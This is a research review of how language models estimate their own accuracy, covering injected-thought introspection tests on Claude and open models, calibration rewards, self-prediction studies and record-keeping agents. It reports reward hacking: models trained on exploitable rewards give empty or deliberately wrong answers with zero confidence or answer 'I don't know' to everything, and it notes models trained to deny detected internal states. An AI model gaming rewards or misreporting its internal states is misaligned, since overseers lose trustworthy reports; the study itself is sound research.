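*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats this argument and adds that training rewards may favour long, confident answers whether or not they are accurate. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* uses it to help explain why standard training harms calibration. The mathematics is hard to dispute, but it shows only which behaviour scores highest, not how much of a model's guessing comes from benchmarks. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under both kinds of grading.

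### Frequencies, internal signals and stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would realise the model was guessing, but a user normally sees only one. A model can be calibrated in how often it gives each answer over many samples without any single answer showing how uncertain it is.

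A model may also have internal signals that track what it knows. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) describes an earlier case study of how a model distinguishes names it knows about from names it doesn't. The mechanism for this appeared to work separately from the ones that retrieved facts about the person or thing. Lindsey concludes that a model can use such a self-modelling circuit to answer questions about its own knowledge without introspecting on its activity. The circuit is a simple reliability model, but it could mislead when a name is familiar and the model lacks the particular fact. People have a similar weakness, since they often judge whether they will remember something by how familiar it seems.

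The confidence a model states when asked is itself generated text, and it may reflect neither the frequencies nor the internal signals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. Since the answer is the same, at least one of the two confidence levels must be wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues did not test stated confidence, and their theory doesn't imply that it will be calibrated. Liu and colleagues find the wider literature divided, with some studies reporting something like metacognition and others finding models' confidence judgements far from effective.

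### Detecting an injected thought

A model that could observe its own internal signals might report them accurately. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether the company's Claude models can observe their own internal activity. The experiments did not measure whether the models' answers were right, so they provide only indirect evidence about reliability.

For each of 50 words, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activity for other words to get a pattern representing the concept. Lindsey added this pattern to the model's activity while it read a prompt explaining that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind and asking whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.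 The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have noticed the concept by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was at the most favourable strength and location in the network. The released Claude models reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. The injections did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without describing the experiment, the model seemed aware of the injected concept in just 2 of 50 trials.

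Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and suggests a modest explanation for it, a mechanism that responds when the network's activity is abnormal for the context. Lindsey also doubts that the other details in the models' reports, such as how a thought feels, have any basis in the models' internal states.

### The dispute over introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that this evidence does not show introspection in a strong sense, which requires a model's report to meet two conditions. The report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't explain, and it must come from a representation of those states. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever its activity exceeded some level would meet only the first condition.

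Some earlier experiments fail even the first test. In one, researchers gave models a fact that contradicted what they knew, such as that Rome is the capital of France. They sorted the cases into three classes according to how strongly the model's activity favoured each answer, and asked the model to predict the class from examples. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time on one measure and 54% on another. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the network's initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and these scored 50% and 55%. Success on this task therefore requires no access to internal states. The comparison doesn't show how the model made its predictions, because the classifiers could learn from more examples than the 30 the model received.

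Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition, because the injection does not appear in the text. But every injection also made the model's state unusual, so a model could succeed by detecting any unusual state. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, in which they wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activity. A model that specifically detects interference with its activity should distinguish these trials from injections.

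Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when the only two answers available were an injection or nothing, but they also labelled many of the obsession prompts as injections. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer, "the text was manipulated", Llama performed near chance and Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced the original result and also failed the version with three answers. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an intervention of any kind.

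These results support Lindsey's own suggestion of an anomaly detector more than they contradict the experiment. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the new test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, and they don't claim that models lack introspection. They also accept that telling the two kinds of manipulation apart would not prove introspection, since a model could learn to recognise each by some simple signature. *Latent Introspection* (2026) detected injections in an open Qwen model, but it doesn't settle whether the signal it found would distinguish the two kinds of manipulation.

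Singh and colleagues think settling the matter will require evidence from inside the network. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides some for Gemma 3 27B. In that model, many features each respond weakly to a disturbance in a particular direction. Together they suppress a smaller set of features that otherwise make the model answer "no". This looks like an anomaly detector, though more complicated than a single threshold. A separate mechanism later in the network identifies the concept.

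The ability to report injected thoughts comes from post-training. Lindsey found that base models often reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and none detected real injections better than chance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the model OLMo at each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't, but after DPO it did so 9.8 points more often. In the Mistral comparison, DPO was the stage that damaged semantic calibration. The two experiments used different models, but they suggest that calibrated frequencies and the ability to report on internal states have different origins, so improving one needn't improve the other.

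Post-training can also hide what a model detects. When researchers removed the pattern of activity that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate for injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts. In Qwen, signs of the injection were visible in the middle of the network even though the model denied it in its answers. Adding an accurate explanation of the mechanism to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it has no internal signal to report.

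## Training language models to predict their own accuracy

Post-training tends to make language models overconfident. Developers can counter this by training a model to state the chance that its answer is right. This requires marked answers, as training a loss predictor does. Unlike a loss predictor, the language model predicts its own errors, so it might be able to use internal signals about what it knows.

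Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues began this line of work in 2022 with *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They measured a model's success on a set of questions and trained it to predict that success from the question alone. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) note in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* that the model's predictions improved only on questions like those in training. Later researchers have looked for better training signals and tried to find out what the trained models learn.

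### A reward for honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Their models write an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

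*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for that answer.

Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 60%, it earns 0.84 when it is right and loses 0.36 when it is wrong, which averages 0.36. If it states 100%, it earns 1 or loses 1, which averages only 0.20. For an answer with chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

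*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence *q* equal to *p*, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. The confidence term therefore doesn't conflict with accuracy.

### Rewards that favour wrong answers

A model can be perfectly calibrated by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, such an answer would score 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would average −0.24. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that reward alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

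Adding one point for a right answer solves the problem for the Brier score but not for log loss. With log loss, the reward is then 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The table shows the average reward of a model that states its true chance of being right.

| Chance of being right | Correctness minus Brier score | Correctness minus log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
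| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below about 65%, because a right answer given with low confidence is heavily penalized. At a stated confidence of 10%, a right answer scores −1.30 and a wrong one −0.11. The penalty for being right grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero, so no fixed bonus for correctness can always outweigh it.

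Damani and colleagues confirmed this with a toy task. A model saw up to five draws from a random process with five possible outcomes and had to predict the next draw, but it could decline by giving an invalid answer with zero confidence. When trained with log loss, the model declined almost every time and got nothing right, whereas training with the Brier score made it right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The log-loss model did not fail this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, where its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier model.

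In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that, on realistic datasets, models trained on exploitable rewards can learn to answer some questions wrongly on purpose, while models trained on sound rewards resist this.

They also worked out which rewards never favor a deliberate mistake. Suppose a right answer with stated confidence *q* earns *f*(*q*), a wrong one earns *g*(*q*), and a model earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right, *p*. An honest model's average reward then rises with *p* at the rate *f*(*p*) − *g*(*p*), so a deliberate mistake never pays off if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every stated confidence. Doubling the weight on the Brier score breaks this rule. An honest model would then earn 2*p*² − *p* on average, which is negative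 when *p* is below 50%, while a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence would earn 0.

Tan and colleagues prove that every sound reward is equivalent to fixed bonuses plus a mixture of the tests that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in which a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points at a confidence threshold of *t*. A model that states confidence *q* would answer in every test with a threshold below *q*. Averaging its scores over all thresholds with weight 2(1 − *t*) gives 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues used.

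Weighting all thresholds equally gives a reward of *q* for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. The penalty for a confident mistake is then unlimited, but a wrong answer never scores higher than a right one. This reward penalises overstatement more than understatement. If the true chance is 60%, stating 80% lowers the expected reward by 0.077 and stating 40% lowers it by 0.038, whereas the reward of Damani and colleagues falls by 0.04 in either case. A perfectly trained model would state its true chance of being right under both rewards. In practice, Tan and colleagues found that models trained on lopsided rewards tended to err in the direction that was penalised less, so a developer more worried about overconfidence can choose a reward that penalises it more.

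### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| | Reward for correctness only | Reward with confidence term |
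|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Other datasets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Other datasets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. The new reward corrected this with little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from matching average confidence to average accuracy. The average Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62% of the time and stated 62% confidence in every answer would score 0.24.

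On the unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidence scores separated its better answers from its worse ones about as well as on HotpotQA, but they matched its actual accuracy less closely, with a calibration error seven times as high. The scores were also less consistent with each other. When the model gave several mutually exclusive answers to one question on different attempts, its confidence in them often added up to more than 100%.

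Training on mathematics transferred less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 elsewhere. The benefit also depended on the model. Qwen3-8B's calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. OLMo 2's fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but its AUROC was just 0.58, so the model had learned little more than its average accuracy.

The written analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained with that reward to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write an analysis lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

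Damani and colleagues also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers of the model trained only for correctness. It did nearly as well on HotpotQA, with an AUROC of 0.66, but reached only 0.58 on the other datasets. They suggest that a model judging its own answers may benefit from the internal information it used to produce them. They offer other explanations, such as the constant adjustment needed to keep up with a model that is still improving.

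### What the trained confidence tracks

An AUROC of 0.68 doesn't reveal what a model bases its confidence on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, designed an experiment to find out. They used ten open models and multiple-choice questions, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. This allowed the researchers to read the probability of every option directly from the network. They define a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gives to the right option. They measure output consistency as

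1 − *H*/ln *M*,

where *H* is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and *M* is the number of options. The result is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always chooses the same one. The table gives examples with four options.

| Probabilities of options A, B, C and D | Output consistency | Accuracy if A is right | Accuracy if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
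| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.32 | 70% | 10% |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.88 | 97% | 1% |

In the last row, the model is equally consistent whether it is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so a model that only monitors its own consistency can't distinguish the two cases.

Yax and colleagues took questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects such as physics and law), MedMCQA (medicine), and a set of generated arithmetic problems. They used both four-option and ten-option versions of MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems, which made five variants. They kept whole topics out of training to test the models on, including philosophy and history in MMLU-Pro, ophthalmology in MedMCQA, and multiplication by a one-digit number in arithmetic.

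Each model read a question and its options, and predicted its accuracy before answering. Training adjusted a small set of added weights and a *probe*, a simple formula that turns the network's final activity into a number between 0 and 1. It minimised the squared gap between the prediction and the original model's accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that a probe works better than training a model to write its confidence as text. With the added weights in place, the model can no longer answer questions, and is in effect a loss predictor built from a copy of the model whose loss it predicts.

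On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards, and it rose for every model and dataset. But the untrained models had to write their confidence as a percentage, while the trained ones used the probe, so part of the gain may come from the change in how confidence was measured.

On the held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence matched its accuracy on questions it reliably got right, but was far too high on many questions it reliably got wrong. The model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower than that on many questions. Its confidence correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). Most models showed the same pattern on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA.

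The training objective produces this pattern when a model can't distinguish its confident mistakes from its confident correct answers. Suppose a model gives 97% to one option on each of 100 questions, and that option is right on 80 of them. If the model can't distinguish those 80 from the rest, it minimises its squared error by predicting its average accuracy, about 78%, for all 100. Its predictions are then well calibrated on average, but 77 percentage points too high on each of the 20 mistakes. To predict an accuracy below 25%, the model would need information that its top option was probably wrong, and it could use that information to choose a different one.

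Arithmetic gave the opposite result. After Qwen3.5-9B was trained on arithmetic problems with four options, its confidence correlated 0.99 with accuracy on the held-out problems and 0.84 with output consistency. The model therefore reported low confidence in many of the wrong answers it gave consistently.

### Distance from the training questions

Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic was different because its held-out problems closely resembled the training problems. To check, they tested every trained model on all five variants. The predictions of models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but output consistency on science and medicine. The predictions of models trained on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA tracked output consistency on every variant, including arithmetic.

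They then used an embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, to calculate how far each of 38,581 test questions was, on average, from the 100 most similar questions in each training set. They also checked whether confidence on each question, averaged over all models, was closer to accuracy or to output consistency. Confidence tended to be closer to accuracy on questions near the training questions and closer to output consistency on those further away. The correlation between distance and this difference in closeness was 0.49. Part of it may reflect the contrast between arithmetic and everything else, because arithmetic problems are also much more alike than questions about medicine.

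Early in training on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the models' confidence followed output consistency on all questions. Later, the models learned their accuracy on the individual training questions almost perfectly, but this did not carry over to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare output consistency to first-person knowledge, which a model can read from its own state on any question. They compare accuracy tracking to the third-person knowledge an observer could gain by watching the model's results, which is of little use on topics the observer hasn't seen.

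The output probabilities are computed from the network's final activity, so the probe could just have been detecting consistency there. Yax and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the probe in the middle of the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell to 0.55, but confidence still tracked output consistency. The models' advantage in tracking accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared, which suggests that this ability depends on later parts of the network.

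The arithmetic result may also have a simpler explanation than a memory of past performance. The training data included the models' accuracy on 108,000 problems, which indirectly revealed which options were right. The copy that made the predictions may have learned to do the sums better than the original model, which would let it recognise the original's mistakes. Yax and colleagues' results don't distinguish between this explanation and their own.

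The study used models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a single processor. Larger models that reason before answering might detect more of their confident mistakes, because a second line of reasoning can contradict the first. The study also covers only multiple-choice questions and uses only one embedding model to measure distance.

Yax and colleagues argue that the consistency of a model's outputs may be its best internal signal of accuracy, because a model can give a false answer as consistently as a true one. They cite an experiment by Caziot and Mamassian (2021) in which people's confidence in what they saw also tracked the consistency of their judgments more closely than their accuracy.

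### Asking a model whether it knows

Park and colleagues trained models to make a simpler judgement. They asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. The model earned one point for answering correctly and another if its "yes" or "no" matched the result. If its chance of being right is *p*, it earns 2*p* on average by saying "yes" and 1 by saying "no", so it should say "yes" when *p* is above 50%. Below 50%, it earns 1 on average whatever *p* is, so neither a deliberate mistake nor a better attempt increases its reward. When the researchers rewarded only the match, the model learned to reply "I don't know" to every question until they lowered the learning rate.

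Ordinary training methods can't easily reward agreement between two separate conversations, so Park and colleagues used an evolution strategy. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, scored every copy on both questions, and shifted the model towards the changes that scored well.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5 were tested by comparing the probability of "yes" with whether the answer was right. Training raised the AUROC from between 0.60 and 0.68 to about 0.75. By contrast, a standard method for training calibration reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's calibration error from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised its AUROC only from 0.60 to 0.64. A model can therefore learn how often it is right without getting much better at telling which answers are right.

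Park and colleagues measured discrimination in yes-or-no replies with *d′*, which compares the rate of "yes" replies when the model's answer is right with the rate when it is wrong, after converting both rates to z-scores. A *d′* of 0 is chance, and rates of 70% and 30% give a *d′* of about 1.05. The 3-billion-parameter model improved from 0.29 to 1.02 on trivia.

The improvement carried over to three other collections of factual questions and, in the smallest model, to questions in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. On one collection, however, the 3-billion-parameter model's *d′* rose from 0.34 to 0.84 while the share of its "yes" and "no" replies that were correct fell from 83% to 62%, because after training it said "yes" to too many questions that it went on to get wrong. As with the models that Damani and colleagues trained, discrimination transferred better than the overall level of confidence.

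Park and colleagues also tested whether the skill applies to newly learned facts. They taught the smallest model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained its self-assessment on ordinary trivia. Its *d′* on the fictional questions rose from 0.20 to 0.65. They conclude that the model's reports draw on its knowledge rather than on how familiar the question seems. This is doubtful, because the model had already seen the questions it was taught, so familiarity could help it identify the answers it knew. The model's "yes" and "no" replies were also correct only 49% of the time, the same as if it had always said "no", so it must have said "yes" very rarely, and the rise in *d′* depends on few replies.

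These experiments don't show which signal the models use. A model could also improve its discrimination on unfamiliar questions and in other languages by saying "yes" whenever its answers were consistent. To find out, one would have to check how often the trained models say "yes" to questions they consistently get wrong.

### Whether another model can judge as well

If a model has private knowledge of its own accuracy, it should predict its own successes better than another equally capable model can. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether their own and each other's answers to exam questions would be correct. In one version the predictor saw the answer, and in the other only the question. The table gives the AUROC of each predictor.

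| | Qwen as predictor | Llama as predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's answers, answer shown | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama's answers, answer shown | 0.875 | 0.788 |
| Qwen's answers, question only | 0.763 | 0.732 |
| Llama's answers, question only | 0.753 | 0.747 |

When the predictor was shown the answer, Qwen predicted whether Llama's answers were correct much more accurately than Llama did. Qwen scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama 78.3%, so Qwen can recognise more of the wrong answers. Llama is also likely to repeat its confident mistakes when it checks its answers, because it relies on the same false information.

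The version without the answer is a fairer test of self-knowledge, because knowing more about the subject gives a predictor less of an advantage. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that Qwen and Llama predicted Llama's success with similar accuracy (78.2% and 77.6%). But always predicting success would also have been right about 78% of the time, so the AUROC is more informative.

By that measure, the models show weak evidence of self-knowledge. Qwen's lead over Llama is 0.031 on Qwen's own questions and only 0.006 on Llama's. Two pairs of smaller models show the same tendency more weakly. The advantage of predicting oneself averages about 0.01 across the three pairs, which may be due to chance and is too small to matter much in practice.

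Because a model gains little from judging itself, Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers from eight models, marked correct or incorrect. It predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a copy trained only on Llama3.1-8B's answers. It also predicted Qwen3-8B's own correctness better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's answers, with an AUROC of 0.867 against 0.835. The model trained on all eight had about eight times as many marked answers as each single-model copy, which may explain some of its lead. But it also outperformed the copy trained only on Phi-3-mini's answers at predicting Phi-3-mini's correctness, although its own training data included no answers from Phi-3-mini.

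Xiao and colleagues attribute this success to learning from the models' past results. In one test, however, they removed the name of the model that had answered, leaving the predictor with only the question and the chosen option, and the AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the predictor's skill in that test therefore came from assessing whether an answer was plausible, and little came from information about a particular model's weaknesses.

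The general predictor was also poorly calibrated on new material. After training on the exam questions, it ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a specialist trained on trivia, but its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the specialist. Adjusting its confidence with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. This kind of adjustment needs few marked answers because it only has to correct the level of confidence, not the ranking.

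### Private signals and shared difficulties

These results need not conflict with Yax and colleagues' description of output consistency as a form of first-person knowledge, because a signal can come from a model's own state without giving the model an advantage over outsiders. The same questions tend to be hard for different models. If Llama is uncertain between options on a question, Qwen may well be too, so Qwen's uncertainty can substitute for Llama's. In the test that provided only the question, the predictor that Xiao and colleagues trained on eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than the specialists, which suggests that much of what makes a question difficult is common to all eight models.

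The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to about whether a record of past results generalises. Yax and colleagues found that accuracy tracking did not extend far beyond the training questions. Xiao and colleagues found that learning from past results transferred to new models, but those models answered questions from the same exam. When the subject matter changed, the general predictor's calibration got worse, much as Yax and colleagues' results would suggest.

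Both studies imply that a model has difficulty identifying its own confident mistakes. Suppose the assistant from the earlier examples gives high confidence to a rule that a recent amendment has changed. Its answers will be consistent, so training it on chemistry questions would not teach it to lower its confidence in them. Training it on marked answers about recently amended statutes could, and so could using a second model whose training text covers the amendment. A second model with the same outdated training text would probably give the same wrong answer.

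It is still unclear whether a model has any useful private knowledge. Damani and colleagues trained a separate judge that did worse on unfamiliar datasets than the model that judged itself. This suggests that a model has an advantage in judging itself, but the separate judge learned from a different model's answers and by a different training method. A more direct test would combine the two designs by training one model to predict another's output consistency, then comparing its predictions with the other model's predictions about itself on topics neither had seen in training. If the outside model did as well, even the first-person signal would be only an estimate of which questions are hard.

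## Learning from a record of one's own successes and failures

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from its mistakes the way a loss predictor does in training. But if its earlier attempts and their results stay in the prompt, it has the same kind of record as the beta-binomial learner and could lower its confidence after each failure.

### Nine contracts in a row

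Barkan and colleagues tested this with the job offers described in the first section. Each model received nine offers in a row for short Python programs, and stated its chance of success before accepting or declining each one. Its prompt kept a record of its earlier decisions and programs, and of how many dollars it had gained or lost.

The researchers made half the contracts solvable. They drew these from 271 tasks that every model had solved in an earlier test, and the rest from 193 tasks that every model had failed. Each possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts appears once among the 512 sequences. A model that accepts every contract therefore breaks even on average, as does one that accepts none.

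Every model remained overconfident, and its average stated chance of success was still above 50% on the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 lowered their estimates, accepted far fewer contracts and earned much more. Claude Sonnet 3.5 needed only four contracts to reach the right acceptance rate. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

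A system can learn from its results and still give an estimate above 50%, because eight results are not much evidence against a strong prior. A beta-binomial learner that started from Beta(8, 2), accepted the first eight contracts and failed half of them would estimate a 67% chance of success on the ninth. Starting from Beta(1.6, 0.4), it would estimate 56%. But either learner's estimate would have moved a long way from 80%, and GPT-4.1's did not.

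The researchers also helped the models by instructing them to keep past failures in mind and telling them that accepting a contract and then failing "indicates that you were overconfident". Some of the new caution may come from following that instruction, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would learn from the results alone. Other parts of the design made the test harder. A declined contract gave no feedback, so a cautious model had less to learn from, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning to stop models from solving the task before stating a probability. The newest models they tested date from 2025.

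### Caution without knowledge of weak spots

The successful models earned more mainly because they declined more contracts. Their AUROC rose only slightly. It also rose slightly for most other models and fell for several smaller ones.

The illustrative figures in the table show how profit can rise without any improvement in discrimination. The lenient and strict models have the same AUROC, about 0.77, if their confidence follows bell curves of equal width.

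| | Solvable contracts accepted | Unsolvable contracts accepted | Average profit per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Declines half at random | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Lenient | 98% | 84% | $0.07 |
| Strict | 70% | 30% | $0.20 |
| Perfect judgement | 100% | 0% | $0.50 |

Declining contracts at random earns nothing, so the Sonnet models must already have had some ability to recognise hard tasks. At first they rarely used it because they were confident enough to accept nearly every contract. A few failures made them more selective, and the contracts they then declined were mostly the ones they had been least sure about.

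A model that had learned where it was weak would, for example, respond to failing two contracts that involved dates by lowering its estimate for the next contract about dates and leaving its other estimates unchanged. This would raise its AUROC. Models had little chance to learn such patterns in the experiment, since they saw at most eight results on randomly chosen tasks. The experiment shows that some models can learn general caution from a short record, but is a weak test of whether they could learn more from a longer one.

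Acceptance rates fell much further than stated confidence, which Barkan and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. For each level of accumulated profit, they found the stated chance that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A model at this threshold should be indifferent between accepting and declining, which reveals how it values money. Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts only contracts that it rates above 80%. If *u* is the value it places on a given profit, with *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, then

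0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × *u*(−1) = 0,

so *u*(−1) is −4. The model acts as if losing a dollar were four times as bad as gaining one is good. But the same behaviour would fit a model that doesn't mind risk and treats its own "80%" as an even chance. Barkan and colleagues accept that stated confidence may differ from whatever guides the decision, although it predicted the decisions well.

### Longer records

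Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, gave four models a record of their own results. Each model first spent 50 rounds answering multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and stating its confidence in each answer. A scoring rule based on log loss added 55 points for a right answer at 90% confidence and subtracted 87 for a wrong one. The prompt for each new question then included the record of all 50 rounds, the model's accuracy, its average confidence and a label such as "overconfident". The new questions covered academic subjects, trivia and school mathematics.

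The record reduced the average calibration error from 0.311 to 0.279. Asking the models to reason step by step, without any record, reduced it to 0.166, largely because accuracy rose from 64% to 78%, bringing it closer to the models' high confidence. With both, the error was 0.130. But adding the record to the reasoning lowered the average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.677, so again the models adjusted their general level of confidence without getting better at picking out their mistakes. They could hardly have learned to pick them out from this record, because it covered questions about misconceptions and didn't show which kinds of mathematics a model tends to get wrong.

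Records of similar questions can work better. Xiao and colleagues had one model judge another model's answers, and showed the judge the five most similar past questions with the other model's answers and how they had been marked. With these examples, Qwen3-32B's AUROC as the judge rose from 0.833 to 0.862 on Llama3.1-8B's answers and from 0.725 to 0.796 on Gemma3-27B's. A smaller judge did slightly worse with the examples than without them. The larger judge may have learned about the other models' weaknesses, or it may have picked up facts from the examples that helped it check the new answer.

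### Records that outlast a conversation

Xiao and colleagues point out that human forecasters can track their past predictions, while language models generally have no built-in record of their performance. Developers can keep such a record outside the model. *MetaCogAgent* (Wang and Shu, 2026) stores a success rate for each of three GPT-4 agents in five skills, such as coding and mathematics. After each task, it updates the rate for the relevant skill with a fixed learning rate of 0.1, so one failure lowers a rate of 80% to 72%, and older results gradually count for less.

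Before each task, the system combined this rate with the agent's stated confidence, which got 60% of the weight. If the result was too low, the system looked for a more confident agent, and if it found none, all three agents answered and voted. The full system solved 82.4% of 700 tasks, compared with 79.2% when the stored rates never changed, a difference of about 22 tasks. The three agents were copies of one model with different instructions, so they probably had less to learn about each other's strengths than different models would have. The main settings, including the learning rate of 0.1, were the ones that scored best on these same tasks.

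An agent's opinion of itself can instead serve as a prior, which matters less as its results accumulate. In *CADMAS-CTX* (2026), each agent counts its colleagues' successes and failures, separately for each skill and type of situation. A colleague that declares a confidence *c* starts with the prior Beta(*κc*, *κ*(1 − *c*)), where *κ* is a small number that sets the declaration's weight. If *κ* is 2, a colleague that declares 90% and then succeeds at 3 of 10 tasks has an expected success rate of (1.8 + 3)/12, or 40%.

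The quality of such a record depends on who judges the results. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design proposal, keeps a Beta distribution for each family of tasks and updates it only from verified outcomes. This would prevent the mistake of the assistant that counted every answer without a complaint as correct. A result counts for less if the task was less similar or the evaluator less reliable. The agent's own confidence is one of several inputs, which also include its past performance and external tests.

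### Learning which tasks belong together

All these tallies depend on categories that somebody chose. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a predictor that learns which tasks are similar. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters that learned to play Little-Zoo, a text game where players pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. Each goal combines an instruction with a set of available objects. About 80% of the goals are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water for the plants its prey would eat.

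The predictor, a second copy of the language model with a small network on top, reads a goal and estimates the agent's chance of success. After each batch of attempts, it trains on the most recent goals and outcomes, so old results drop out of the training data as the agent improves. Training also changes the copy's internal representation of goals, so that goals with similar chances of success lie close together. A success on one goal can therefore raise the estimate for related goals that the agent has never tried. When Gaven and colleagues froze the copy and trained only the small network, the results were poor.

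The agent used these estimates to choose what to practise. It compared each goal's current estimate with one from an earlier version of the predictor. It picked goals more often when the two differed more, because a changing success rate suggests that practice is having an effect. With 25,000 goals, this was the only method that reached 90% success in every category without being given the categories by an expert.

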